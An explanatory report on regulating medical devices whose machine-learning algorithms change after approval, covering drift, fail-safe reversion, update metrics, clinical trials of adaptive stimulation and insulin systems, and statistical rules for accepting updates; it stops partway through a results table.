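# Regulating medical devices that learn and change after approval, and the case for a fail-safe return to baseline function

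## What is an adaptive medical device, and why is it hard to approve?

An adaptive medical device has an algorithm that changes after a regulator has approved the device. The manufacturer may retrain the software on newer patient data and release a new version, or the software may adjust itself during use. Such devices are hard to regulate mostly because the product in use differs from the one the regulator examined. Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* that existing device rules mainly suit conventional products. The gaps they list include a lack of guidance on how to keep validating an algorithm as it adapts.

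### What approval certifies

A product counts as a medical device because of what its maker intends it to do. US law defines a device as any instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A product that works mainly through chemical action in the body is not a device and may be a drug instead. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices in the United States, and its *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* gives examples ranging from tongue depressors to programmable pacemakers and artificial pancreas systems. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has a similar definition that names software and includes prediction and prognosis among the medical purposes.

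A regulator approves a particular design for a stated use, based on the evidence the manufacturer submitted. In the United States, the stated use consists of the intended use, which is the device's general purpose, and the indications for use, which describe the disease and the patients the device is for. The factors that the FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies* lists for judging high-risk devices include who will use the device, the conditions of use, the probable benefit weighed against probable injury, and the device's reliability. Approval is therefore a judgement about a known device in known circumstances, and a change to either can undermine that judgement.

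There are three main routes to the US market. A manufacturer whose device resembles one already on sale usually files a 510(k), which is meant to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the older one, or "substantially equivalent" in the language of the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* describes the route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk device with no such predecessor. Once the FDA grants the request, later manufacturers can use that device as their point of comparison. The strictest route is premarket approval. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, it is reserved for class III devices, such as those that sustain life or carry a potential for unreasonable injury, and requires valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA "clears" a 510(k) and uses "approves" only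 for premarket approval, but this report uses "approval" for all three routes.

In Europe, member states designate organisations called notified bodies, which carry out a conformity assessment, and the manufacturer may then put the CE mark on the product. According to *Medical devices*, an overview from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the assessment usually involves an audit of the manufacturer's quality system and, for some types of device, a review of the technical documents. Team-NB (2025), an association of notified bodies, lists classes IIa, IIb and III as needing this outside assessment, along with the sterile and measuring devices in class I.

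Each system also has a rule for changes. In the US, a regulation quoted in the National Academies' review of device law requires a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, such as a significant change in design or manufacturing process, or for a major change in intended use. For a class III device, the manufacturer files a supplement, which the Code of Federal Regulations (1996) defines as an application to approve a change to an already approved device. European manufacturers must take changes in design or characteristics into account "in a timely manner", and their quality systems must include procedures for managing modifications.

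These rules suit changes that someone can describe in advance and, where necessary, delay until the regulator has answered. Software that alters itself every night gives no opportunity to do this. Even when changes come as discrete releases, the manufacturer has to judge whether retraining on another year of scans "could significantly affect" safety, though the design on paper may look the same after thousands of internal values have changed.

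### Locked, adaptive and continuously learning algorithms

Most of the devices at issue use machine learning. A training program uses examples, such as scans with a known diagnosis, to set the numerical parameters of a model. The trained model then turns a new scan into an output. The following terms classify devices by what happens to these parameters after approval.

A locked algorithm "provides the same result each time the same input is applied" and does not change with use. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), who work at the FDA, quote this definition in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*. They note that AI-enabled devices in clinics have traditionally used locked models as a way to prevent unevaluated behaviour from emerging.

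An adaptive device is one whose algorithm changes after approval, either in distinct versions or continuously. In the versioned form, training happens in separate stages, which Burgon and colleagues call modification steps. A manufacturer might begin one after a known change in the input, a fall in performance, the arrival of a large amount of new data or an advance in technology. The task, such as finding a disease on chest X-rays, stays the same throughout. In continuous learning, the software applies changes to its model automatically, with no human step between the new data and the new behaviour.

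The vocabulary is not settled, so readers should check how each document uses it. Burgon and colleagues reserve "adaptive" for models that change in versions. The FDA's digital health glossary gives "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual machine learning, but describes the changes as typically going through a well-defined process of implementation and validation. That description fits a supervised annual update at least as well as a model updating itself on a hospital server, so two people can agree that "continual learning" should be allowed and have quite different products in mind.

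Updates of any kind have been rare so far. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data. Manufacturers chose what to report, so the true share may be higher, but the figure suggests that most of these products have changed little since reaching the market.

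### Four things that people confuse

"Adaptive" in everyday speech covers several kinds of behaviour that raise very different problems for a reviewer.

Some insulin pumps read the wearer's glucose level from a sensor and raise or lower the dose accordingly. This automatic adjustment of treatment from a sensor reading is called closed-loop control. *When Medical Devices Have a Mind of Their Own* (Boubker, 2022) cites the FDA's September 2016 approval of the first automated insulin delivery device for type 1 diabetes. The dose may change all day, but the rule that converts readings into doses can be fixed, in which case the algorithm is called locked. Given the same readings and settings, a pump with a locked algorithm delivers the same insulin in October as it did in March.

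Now suppose the pump also tunes itself to one patient by re-estimating, every few days, how strongly its wearer responds to insulin. The same glucose reading can now produce different doses at different times, because the wearer's record has changed. The algorithm can still be called locked if its input is the wearer's whole record, since a fixed rule is then working on more data, but not if its input is only the latest reading. A reviewer can largely avoid that argument by asking how far the estimate can move. If it must stay between two stated limits, the manufacturer can test the pump at both limits and at points between them before selling it. A bad estimate is no less serious for the wearer it harms, but it doesn't spread to other patients.

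Other adaptive devices change only when the manufacturer retrains them. González and colleagues give the example of software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, on chest CT scans. The manufacturer collects recent cases from the hospitals that use the product, has experts label them, retrains the model, evaluates it and releases the result. If it does this once a year, the device is adaptive, although each yearly version is a locked algorithm while in service. The manufacturer can test each version before anyone relies on it, but a fault that the tests miss can reach every customer in the same release.

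Continuous learning in use would remove the release altogether. If the same embolism detector learned this way in a hospital, each radiologist's confirmed diagnosis would feed back into the model and change its parameters that evening, and nobody would test the changed model before the first patient the next morning. Two hospitals that installed identical copies in January would have different detectors by summer, each shaped by its own scanners, patients and reporting habits, and evidence about one would only partly apply to the other. A draft technical specification on risk management from ISO, the international standards organisation, likewise distinguishes between models retrained after a period of use and models that learn continuously from patient data.

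One product can combine several of these. An insulin pump might have a fixed control loop, a setting tuned to its wearer and a glucose-prediction model that the company retrains every year. A regulator approving "the algorithm" would then be approving at least three things, each of which can fail in its own way.

### Decay against untested change

A locked algorithm can get worse without changing, so forbidding change after approval would not prevent every decline in performance. Drift is a change over time in patients, equipment or practice that alters how well a device performs. The FDA's glossary lists causes such as shifts in patient demographics, disease trends and the way hospitals collect data. For imaging, González and colleagues add changes in the scanner, its settings and the software that reconstructs the picture from raw measurements.

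When a hospital replaces its CT scanner, the new machine may produce smoother images than those the embolism detector was trained on. Because the detector is locked, it still gives the same output for the same image, but the images have changed, and some of the patterns that used to separate a clot from healthy tissue may be gone. A radiologist would adjust to the new images, but the locked model cannot, and it may keep giving answers with as much apparent confidence as before. González and colleagues note that deep learning models, the usual kind in imaging, tend to make overconfident predictions.

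The mechanism is well understood, but it is less clear how much performance marketed devices have lost. González and colleagues wrote at the end of 2024 that many medical AI products had been on sale for only a few years and had yet to show a critical deterioration. Burgon and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in a controlled experiment with a simulated shift. They trained an image classifier on X-rays, then gradually changed the mix of patients and X-ray equipment over four updates, with 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing at each stage. Performance stayed fairly stable when the whole model could retrain, but declined over the four updates when they froze everything except the final layer. Every stage had equal numbers of patients with and without the disease, so a change in prevalence cannot explain the decline, and they repeated each experiment 25 times. A partly frozen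 model in a simulated shift still differs from a locked product in a working hospital. The experiment supports the claim that a restricted model can fall behind a changing population, but it does not show how fast any particular device will do so.

Letting the model change brings the opposite risk. If a manufacturer continues training on new cases, the model can fit them too closely and lose what it learned from the old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The embolism detector might improve on the new scanner and fail on the old one that a satellite clinic still uses. Training on all the data together would help, but González and colleagues point out that privacy law may have made some of the original data unavailable, or that this may require too much computation. New data can also introduce new biases. Boubker worries more broadly that continuous learning might fundamentally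 alter a device after it reaches the market, so that the evidence behind the approval would no longer describe the product. She nevertheless concludes that the framework the FDA proposed in 2019 put effective limits on such algorithms while leaving manufacturers room to adapt them.

Burgon and colleagues present versioned updates as a potential middle ground, since every modification step gives evaluators a clear point at which to test. This works only if updates arrive before the decay in performance matters. Until recently, according to González and colleagues, an updated device had to go through approval again in both the United States and the European Union, and the cost discouraged small firms in particular. In July 2023, only seven of the 35 notified bodies followed by one tracking service were offering audits within a year. Requiring a full review of every change would protect patients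 from untested versions but expose them to the outdated one during the wait. Regulators have tried to shorten that wait by approving some changes in advance, along with the device itself, through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

Regulators have not settled the harder cases. In April 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. It covers machine-learning devices in general, with a caution that adaptive models "may warrant additional considerations" and that parts of their life cycle may differ. The FDA's device centre has asked for outside suggestions on how to identify and address performance drift, in a discussion paper covered in RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*.

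### The idea of a baseline

González and colleagues write that when a product's deterioration is found late, the hospital must take it out of routine use until the manufacturer has updated it. Without an embolism detector, clinicians may have to return to reading scans unaided, but stopping a pump that someone is wearing overnight can itself be dangerous.

Fail-safe reversion is meant to solve this problem by returning an adaptive device to a baseline function when the device, or someone watching it, detects a fault or a loss of performance. The baseline is a simpler or earlier behaviour that was validated before the adaptation began. For the pump it might be a preset rate of insulin, and for the detector last year's version of the model. The device may revert at once by entering a fallback mode, or the manufacturer may do so more slowly by reinstating earlier software. The proposal is attractive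 because it would let devices adapt without making patients depend entirely on the adaptation's success. However, drift can affect the baseline too, since last year's model was validated on last year's patients and scanners and may have been replaced because it no longer suited newer ones.

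## How is the benefit of adaptation measured?

The benefit of an adaptation is how much better the adapted device performs than the unadapted device would have on the same patients at the same time. The unadapted device is often also the baseline to which the device would revert. A manufacturer that knows how last year's version performs on this year's patients therefore knows both how much the update improved performance and what patients would lose if the device reverted.

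### Why last year's score is the wrong comparison

Comparing this year's score with last year's is easier, but it doesn't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of changes in patients or scanners. If the maker of the embolism detector tests each yearly version on that year's scans, larger clots in the new scans would raise the score even if retraining achieved nothing. A new scanner that produces smoother images could lower the score even if retraining prevented a much bigger fall.

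Burgon and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary products whose scores both rise from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update. In the first, the old model would also have scored 0.8 on the new data, so the update added nothing. In the second, the old model would still have scored 0.6, so the whole gain came from the update. An easier test set can therefore lead people to trust a model more than they should. If the training data have shifted in the same way, the new model may also overfit to them and perform worse in the clinic while its measured score rises.

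Using a fixed test set would remove the ambiguity, but developers who keep tuning a model against the same patients end up fitting it to those patients. The test set also gradually stops resembling the people the device now serves. Burgon and colleagues therefore let the test data change and run both the old and new models on the new data. For software that reads images, this takes little effort and puts no patient at risk, since developers can run both versions on the same stored scans.

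### Learning, potential and retention

The method consists of three measurements. S(M | D) stands for the score of model M on test dataset D, and the score can be any measure that suits the task. Learning is the improvement that the update brings on current data:

learning = S(new model | new data) − S(old model | new data)

Potential is the amount by which the old model's score drops when it meets the new data:

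potential = S(old model | old data) − S(old model | new data)

The name is slightly confusing because a positive potential means the old model has got worse. "Potential" refers to the lost performance that an update might recover.

The old model's score on the new data appears in both formulas, so it cancels when one subtracts potential from learning:

learning − potential = S(new model | new data) − S(old model | old data)

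The right-hand side is the change that a year-on-year comparison would show. It is always the difference between two quantities, so very different pairs can produce the same result.

Suppose the old detector scored 0.80 on last year's scans and scores 0.70 on this year's, while the retrained detector scores 0.78 on this year's. Learning is 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08, potential is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, and the observed change is 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02. The update recovered four-fifths of the loss, although comparing only 0.80 with 0.78 would suggest that it had made the detector slightly worse. Going back to the old version would lower the score on this year's scans by 0.08.

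These numbers are uncertain because of sampling error. In their experiments, Burgon and colleagues use a common score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With 150 patients in each group, a measured score of 0.80 has a margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way, which is more than the observed change in the example. Learning is less affected because both models are tested on the same scans, and an unusually hard batch tends to lower both scores. Potential compares two different batches, so chance differences between them affect it more.

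A model can do well on new data partly by forgetting old data, and neither learning nor potential would reveal this. Retention is meant to do so. The manufacturer runs the new model on every earlier test dataset and takes a weighted average of the scores:

retention = sum over all earlier datasets of [weight × S(new model | earlier dataset)]

The most recent of the earlier datasets counts most. A dataset that is t steps older gets a weight proportional to e^(−λt), and the weights add up to 1. The constant λ sets how quickly old data lose importance, and Burgon and colleagues use 0.5. (Their printed formula for scaling the weights omits the first dataset. This is presumably a slip, since at the first update the formula would have nothing to add up.)

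After two updates there are two earlier datasets. The more recent has an unscaled weight of 1 and the original has e^(−0.5), or about 0.607. Dividing each by their total of 1.607 gives 0.622 and 0.378. If the latest model scores 0.80 on the more recent dataset and 0.70 on the original, then:

retention = 0.622 × 0.80 + 0.378 × 0.70 ≈ 0.762

Retention is a level of performance, so measuring a change requires a reference score. One natural reference is the score each earlier model achieved on its own data at the time. In the example, those scores were 0.78 for the more recent dataset and 0.80 for the original, which average 0.788 with the same weights. The latest model has therefore lost roughly 0.025 on patients in the earlier datasets.

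An average can also hide a local failure. Scores of 0.86 and 0.60 would give the same retention of 0.762, although the detector would now perform very badly at a clinic that still uses the original scanner. The weighting worsens this problem over time because the original dataset carries only about a tenth of the weight by the fourth update. Burgon and colleagues let developers tune λ, and note that how much retention matters depends on whether the device is still intended for the earlier populations. A manufacturer that supplies such a clinic would do better to report the score on each old dataset separately.

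The three measurements can also serve as warnings. According to Burgon and colleagues, high potential suggests an unnoticed shift in the patient population if nobody deliberately added a new group of patients. If learning is negative while the overall score rises, the model has got worse and the new test data are worth checking.

### What the simulations found

Burgon and colleagues tried the measurements in three simulations, each with four updates. Two were the chest X-ray experiments that compared a fully retrainable model with a partly frozen one, and the third used a faster shift. The researchers defined patient populations by the archive the images came from and the type of X-ray equipment.

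With the fully retrainable model, potential was highest at the first update, when the new population appeared. Learning followed potential closely, which explains the stable score, and retention was stable too. This is a good outcome because the model adapted to the new patients without losing performance on earlier ones.

The partly frozen model's score declined because learning fell short of potential at every update. Retention stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the problem was too little learning about new patients rather than forgetting about old ones. A manufacturer might fix forgetting by including more of the old data in training, but fixing an inability to learn requires letting the model change more.

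The third simulation passed through three populations in the same number of steps. Potential and learning jumped at the first and third updates, when new populations arrived, and fell at the second and fourth. The score was highest at the second update, when potential was lowest, and Burgon and colleagues attribute this more to easier data than to a better model. At the third update the score dipped while retention rose, apparently because training on harder images also helped with the older ones. A manufacturer looking only at yearly scores might have preferred the second version to the third for the wrong reason.

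The simulations show that the measurements can separate causes that the experimenters already know. They cover one classification task and shifts that the researchers built themselves. Each new dataset also included part of the previous one, which makes forgetting less likely than if a hospital replaced all its scanners at once. The results are averages over 25 repetitions, but a manufacturer releases a single model, so its figures would be noisier. The measurements also don't determine how much learning, or how little forgetting, is enough to release an update. Acceptance rules have to set those thresholds.

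Most importantly, the experiments included no data on patient outcomes. A detector can get better at ranking scans without changing any treatment, perhaps because radiologists were already finding the clots it used to miss.

### Measuring benefit to patients

Researchers can't compare two versions of an insulin pump on the same stored data, as they can with two versions of a scan detector, because each dose changes the glucose readings that follow. If the unadapted pump would have given less insulin at noon, the reading an hour later would have been different, and no stored record contains that reading. For devices that deliver treatment, researchers therefore need a trial that either randomly assigns patients to different devices or gives each patient both treatments in random order (a crossover trial).

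A randomized trial shows whether one treatment works better than another, but it measures the benefit of adaptation only if adaptation is the main difference between them. A new pump may work better than usual care because it doses automatically or because its users get more attention from clinic staff, even if its ability to learn adds nothing. If a device only responds to a sensor by a fixed rule, a trial measures the benefit of closed-loop control, not of learning.

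### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes implanted in the brain. Conventional stimulators deliver pulses of constant strength, although symptoms vary during the day as medication takes effect and wears off. Adaptive stimulators record brain activity through implanted electrodes and adjust the strength in response.

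The best-controlled evidence comes from a blinded, randomised crossover trial in only four men, reported in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2024). Each man received both adaptive and continuous stimulation, and motor symptoms and quality of life were better with adaptive stimulation. The lead author, Carina Oehrn, told Live Science that adaptive stimulation halved the duration of the patients' motor symptoms (*Real-time brain stimulation slashes Parkinson's symptoms by half in trial*).

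*Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier, more detailed account of three patients in the trial. Specialists first spent 11 to 31 months optimising each patient's continuous stimulation. Each patient then named the symptom that still bothered them most. The researchers alternated continuous and adaptive stimulation in random blocks of several days, without telling the patients which was running, until each kind had run for a total of a month. All three patients spent less time with their most bothersome symptom under adaptive stimulation. The opposite symptom, such as involuntary movement in someone troubled by slowness, did not get worse in any of them. Quality of life improved in two of the three, and the third had already rated it at about 90%.

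This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the closed loop, because each patient kept the same implant and the alternative was a carefully tuned constant setting. However, patients received on average 15% more electrical energy during waking hours under adaptive stimulation, so part of the gain could come from more stimulation rather than better timing. The long optimisation beforehand makes this less likely, since the specialists could have chosen a stronger constant setting. A third condition, with the same total energy delivered at times unrelated to the brain signal, would test this explanation directly.

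The 2024 trial does not show a benefit from learning by the implant, because people did the learning before the comparison began. The researchers searched each patient's recordings for the signal that best predicted symptoms, then programmed the implant to reduce stimulation when that signal was high. Mourad (2026), in *Closed-loop cognitive state control*, calls the trial the clearest existing proof that the closed loop itself is beneficial. That is a fair reading of its design, but a trial of four patients cannot show how many others would benefit or by how much.

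The pivotal trial, which tested the feature for commercial approval, was larger but had a weaker comparator. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports on 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were already stable on continuous stimulation. They kept a diary of their "on" time (the hours when their symptoms were well controlled), and the main outcome was "on" time without troublesome involuntary movements. Participants first spent about 30 days on their usual continuous setting. Clinicians then took up to 60 days to set up two adaptive modes, one with a single signal threshold and one with two. Participants who tolerated both modes spent 30 days on each in random order.

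The trial met its goal, but the goal was modest. A participant counted as a success if they lost no more than two hours of good time a day compared with continuous stimulation, a limit the investigators chose after the fact. On this measure, 91% succeeded with the dual-threshold mode and 79% with the single-threshold mode, against a target of 50%. This is evidence that adaptive stimulation is not much worse than continuous stimulation for most people who can use it, but not that 91% of them improved.

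Average good time rose by 1.3 hours a day in the dual-threshold mode and 0.6 hours in the single-threshold mode, according to *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, an overview of the trial by the manufacturer, Medtronic. Individual results varied widely. *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, an earlier conference abstract by Bronte-Stewart, gives an average gain of 1.4 hours for the dual-threshold mode, with a standard deviation of 3.0. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a third of participants would have recorded fewer hours of good time than before, though some of that spread surely comes from the ordinary unreliability of diaries.

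The trial compared continuous stimulation with a later adaptive period, so something other than the adaptation could explain any difference. Continuous stimulation always came first, and the adaptive period followed weeks of extra attention and reprogramming. Participants knew when they had switched and rated their own symptoms. Medtronic acknowledges that it "cannot conclude superiority" of adaptive over continuous stimulation, because the comparison was neither blinded nor randomised. The trial randomised only the order of the two adaptive modes, and it found no significant difference between them.

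Only 45 of the 68 participants reached the evaluation phase, so the success rates cover only people for whom the setup worked. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, which is a meaningful sign of acceptance, but their choice could reflect expectations as well as symptom relief.

In the larger trial, average electrical energy fell by 15% in the single-threshold mode and by 13% in the dual-threshold mode, so more stimulation cannot explain any gain. This helps with the question left by the smaller trial, but the two trials used different brain signals, and the larger one cannot establish that the closed loop caused the improvement. This implant also responds without learning. Clinicians set the signal thresholds and the upper and lower limits of stimulation, and the device adjusts stimulation within those limits.

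### Insulin systems that learn

The iLet bionic pancreas does learn, within limits, without a human approving each adjustment. It is a pump with dosing software, and the user enters only their body weight to start it. In the clearance documents, the FDA (2023) describes three controllers that run in parallel, for background insulin, corrections and meals. Every five minutes they convert the latest glucose reading into a dose, and over time they adapt to the wearer's changing needs. At mealtimes the wearer reports only whether the meal is usual, larger or smaller for them, and the FDA says in its public announcement that the algorithm "learns over time" how to respond.

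*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reported a 13-week trial at 16 US centres. The researchers randomly assigned 326 people aged 6 to 79, 219 to the iLet and 107 to standard care. The main outcome was glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), a blood measure of average glucose over the preceding two or three months. It fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with standard care. After adjustment, the difference was 0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6). People using the iLet also spent about 2.6 more hours a day in the target glucose range.

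The trial could not show whether the iLet changed the risk of rare harms. Ten people using the iLet had an episode of severe hypoglycaemia, meaning glucose so low that they needed someone else's help, while the standard-care group had three episodes in two people. The rates were 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with standard care, but with so few events, chance could easily produce that difference. Both groups spent about the same amount of time at very low glucose.

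This is strong evidence that the whole device works better than standard care, but it does not isolate the effect of the device's learning. People in the standard-care group kept their existing insulin method and used a glucose sensor. About 36% injected insulin several times a day, 29% had a pump with no automation, and 30% had a hybrid closed-loop system, which automates part of the dosing. The iLet differed from most of these methods in its automatic dosing and simpler meal entry as well as its learning. Its users also received blood glucose and ketone meters and guidance on equipment failures. They had more unscheduled visits too, with 24% having at least one, compared with 8% of the standard-care group.

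When Russell and colleagues excluded participants who had already been using a hybrid closed-loop system, the benefit grew from 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, so the iLet probably offered less to people whose dosing was already partly automatic. Differences in glucose appeared within the first four weeks and then stayed stable. That pattern would fit equally well with a device that learns quickly and then has little left to learn, or with one whose benefit comes mostly from automatic dosing.

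Later research has not made the missing comparison. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas in Patients*, a meta-analysis, again compares the iLet with standard care. Pooling such trials estimates the whole device's effect more precisely, but cannot show how much of that effect comes from learning.

A trial of a simpler product came much closer. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) studied 84 adults who injected insulin several times a day and whose HbA1c was at least 7.5%. Everyone received a glucose sensor and the same phone app for calculating doses. For a random half, an algorithm also recommended new dose settings every week, based on the past week's glucose data. After 12 weeks, HbA1c had fallen by 0.55 percentage points with the algorithm and 0.14 without it. The estimated effect was 0.40 points, with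 a wide confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.75.

Because both groups had the same app, this difference comes much closer to measuring the value of adaptation itself. Participants in the comparison group and their doctors still made 65 changes to the settings on their own, so the trial measured what weekly automatic adaptation added to ordinary human adjustment, which is arguably more useful for a clinic to know. People were also involved in the algorithm's group, where participants overrode 41 of the algorithm's 504 recommendations and a clinician had to approve any setting that had moved by more than 30%, which happened 50 times.

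Adaptation to individuals is easy to miss in averages. Total insulin use did not differ between the groups, but by the final week the algorithm had raised both background and mealtime settings for 29% of its users, lowered both for 26%, and moved them in opposite directions for the rest. Time in the target glucose range did not differ between the groups either, although HbA1c did. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that the trial was too small to detect a difference, or that the early-generation sensors were not accurate enough. The participants also knew which version they had, so the finding needs repeating.

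Three earlier randomised trials of similar systems found no improvement in glucose control. One of them, *Safety and efficacy of an adaptive bolus calculator for Type 1 diabetes*, tested ABC4D, which adapts mealtime doses by drawing on similar past cases. Participants used ABC4D and a non-adaptive calculator for 12 weeks each in random order, so the comparator was again well chosen. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review, reports that the trial found no significant difference in daytime glucose control among the 33 people analysed. Participants accepted 79% of the meal doses ABC4D recommended, compared with 94% for the non-adaptive calculator, so the result may reflect a lack of trust as much as a failure of the algorithm.

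Adaptation also helps less when the unadapted device already works well. *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive* (2022) tested an automated insulin system with settings that a program updated from the user's data. Over 13 weeks, the program raised the carbohydrate ratio, which links the size of a meal to its insulin dose, by a median of 45%. Participants' glucose was already very well controlled, and their time in the target range did not improve significantly. Kobayati and colleagues, by contrast, enrolled only people with poor control. The average benefit in one group may therefore be a poor guide to the benefit in another, so a trial should report how well the unadapted treatment was working at the start.

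None of the insulin trials lasted long enough to test the main argument for learning, which is that people change. A child's insulin needs can shift a lot in a year, and a device that learned only at the start might gradually become less suitable. Researchers could test this by giving every participant an iLet for a month, then freezing the learned settings for a random half while letting clinicians adjust those settings by hand. In Burgon and colleagues' terms, any worsening in the frozen group would correspond to "potential", and the gap between the groups to "learning".

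## How can a regulator decide whether an update is safe to accept?

A regulator can treat each proposed update as a statistical decision. The null hypothesis, which stands unless the evidence overturns it, is that the update is not acceptable. The regulator may accept a harmful update, which then reaches every patient who uses the device, or refuse a useful one, which leaves patients with an older version that may be getting worse. Testing on more patients reduces both risks. With a fixed number of patients, a stricter test lets through fewer harmful updates but also blocks more useful ones.

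The regulator can approve a rule for accepting updates in advance and let the manufacturer apply it, instead of deciding on every update itself. The biostatistician Jean Feng and several groups of colleagues, some of them at the FDA, have worked out much of the theory of such rules.

### What counts as an acceptable update

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call an update acceptable if no measure of performance falls by more than a set margin and at least one rises. One of their examples is ContaCT, software that flags suspected blocked arteries on brain scans. Its sensitivity (the share of patients with a blockage that it flags) was 87%, and its specificity (the share of patients without one that it does not flag) was 89%. With a margin of 5 points, an update with 84% sensitivity and 92% specificity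 would be acceptable. An update with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would not be, because sensitivity would fall by 7 points.

Those figures are true values, which a test can only estimate. If 200 patients in the test set have a blockage, a measured sensitivity of 87% has a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way. Even when both versions run on the same scans, a small loss can look like a gain.

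The simplest rule is to accept any update that raises the measured score. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, checked how often this rule fails by rescoring accepted updates on data held back from the start. Across five collections of prediction tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of accepted updates were no better than the model they replaced. Most of these false improvements had shown only small gains. When the measured gain was half a point or less, 38% to 64% of accepted updates were false improvements, compared with 0% to 4% when it was above two points.

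Sunaryono's alternative divides the labelled data into three parts, uses two to choose the update and the third to test it, then rotates the parts. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. In a retrospective test on 12 clinical tasks, the share of false improvements fell from 20% to zero. But the tasks came from only six sources, and the reduction is not statistically clear when the source is the unit of analysis. The average gain per accepted update was also 1.8 to 3.1 times higher than under the simple rule, but rejecting small gains raises that average almost automatically. The average also doesn't measure how many useful updates Sunaryono's rule rejected.

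An average score can also miss changes in areas where nobody expected them. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reports that training a language model on medical material can change a tenth of its legal answers. An accuracy test misses this if the new answers are, on average, as accurate as the old ones. Similarly, a medical device update intended for one scanner could alter results on another, helping some patients and harming as many others.

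### How errors accumulate

Suppose a manufacturer proposes twenty harmful updates, and each faces an independent test with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting it. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance is therefore about 64%:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which all twenty updates are harmful, but most manufacturers would propose some that aren't. If five were harmful, the chance of accepting at least one of them would be about 23%. Software is easy to change, though, and over enough proposals even a small error rate leads the regulator to accept a harmful update.

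One remedy is to divide the 5% among the twenty tests, which is called a Bonferroni correction. Each test then has an error rate of 0.25%, and the overall chance of a wrong acceptance stays below 5%. However, the stricter tests also reject more useful updates. A test that would accept a given improvement 80% of the time at the 5% level would accept it only about 37% of the time at the 0.25% level.

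### Bio-creep

Performance can also decline even when every test result is correct. If a rule allows each version to be one point worse than the version before, ten updates can lose ten points. Statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last. Comparing every version with the original limits the loss to one point, apart from sampling error.

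Feng and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with a 5-point margin. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on sensitivity or specificity, alternating between the two, and 1.25 points better on the other. Every step was acceptable by the definition above. When proposed versions were tested only against the current one, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9% after about nine updates. When they were tested only against the original, both measures ended within a point of where they began.

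Once a device has improved, testing updates only against the original can let through versions much worse than the one in use. In a second simulation, the proposed versions got better for fifteen steps and then alternately worse and better. The original was by then such a low bar that the rule accepted about 43 versions in an average run, including some of these much worse ones. Final sensitivity was 74.9%, above the original's 69.7% but about 5 points below what the other rules achieved, so patients would have lost much of the improvement they already had.

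### Policies that limit bad approvals

Feng and colleagues therefore define a bad approval as one that is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. They propose two policies based on online hypothesis testing, in which tests arrive one after another and nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

The simpler policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. In the experiments the window was 15 steps and the limit 0.2, or on average no more than one bad approval in every five windows. It works like a budget:

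1. When the manufacturer proposes a version, the policy sets aside part of the 0.2 for testing it.
2. The new version faces each approved version in turn, starting with the oldest, and testing stops at the first failure. The whole series needs no further correction, because a bad approval can happen only if the version wrongly passes the first comparison it should have failed.
3. If the evidence is still inconclusive, the version can wait for more patient data, up to a fixed time.
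4. Once those tests have dropped out of the window, their share of the budget becomes available again.

The other policy rewards a good record. It limits a ratio:

expected number of bad approvals ÷ expected value of (1 + number of new benchmarks)

A benchmark is an approved version that has also passed a test of superiority over the previous benchmark. Each new benchmark adds to the budget, so a manufacturer whose updates bring clear improvements can move faster. Feng and colleagues chose not to divide by the number of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two nearly identical versions. The policy also limits the proportion of benchmarks that are not real improvements.

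The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version in four of the simulations, each of which they ran 50 times.

| Rule | Gradual decline | Rise and fall | Retraining on growing data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
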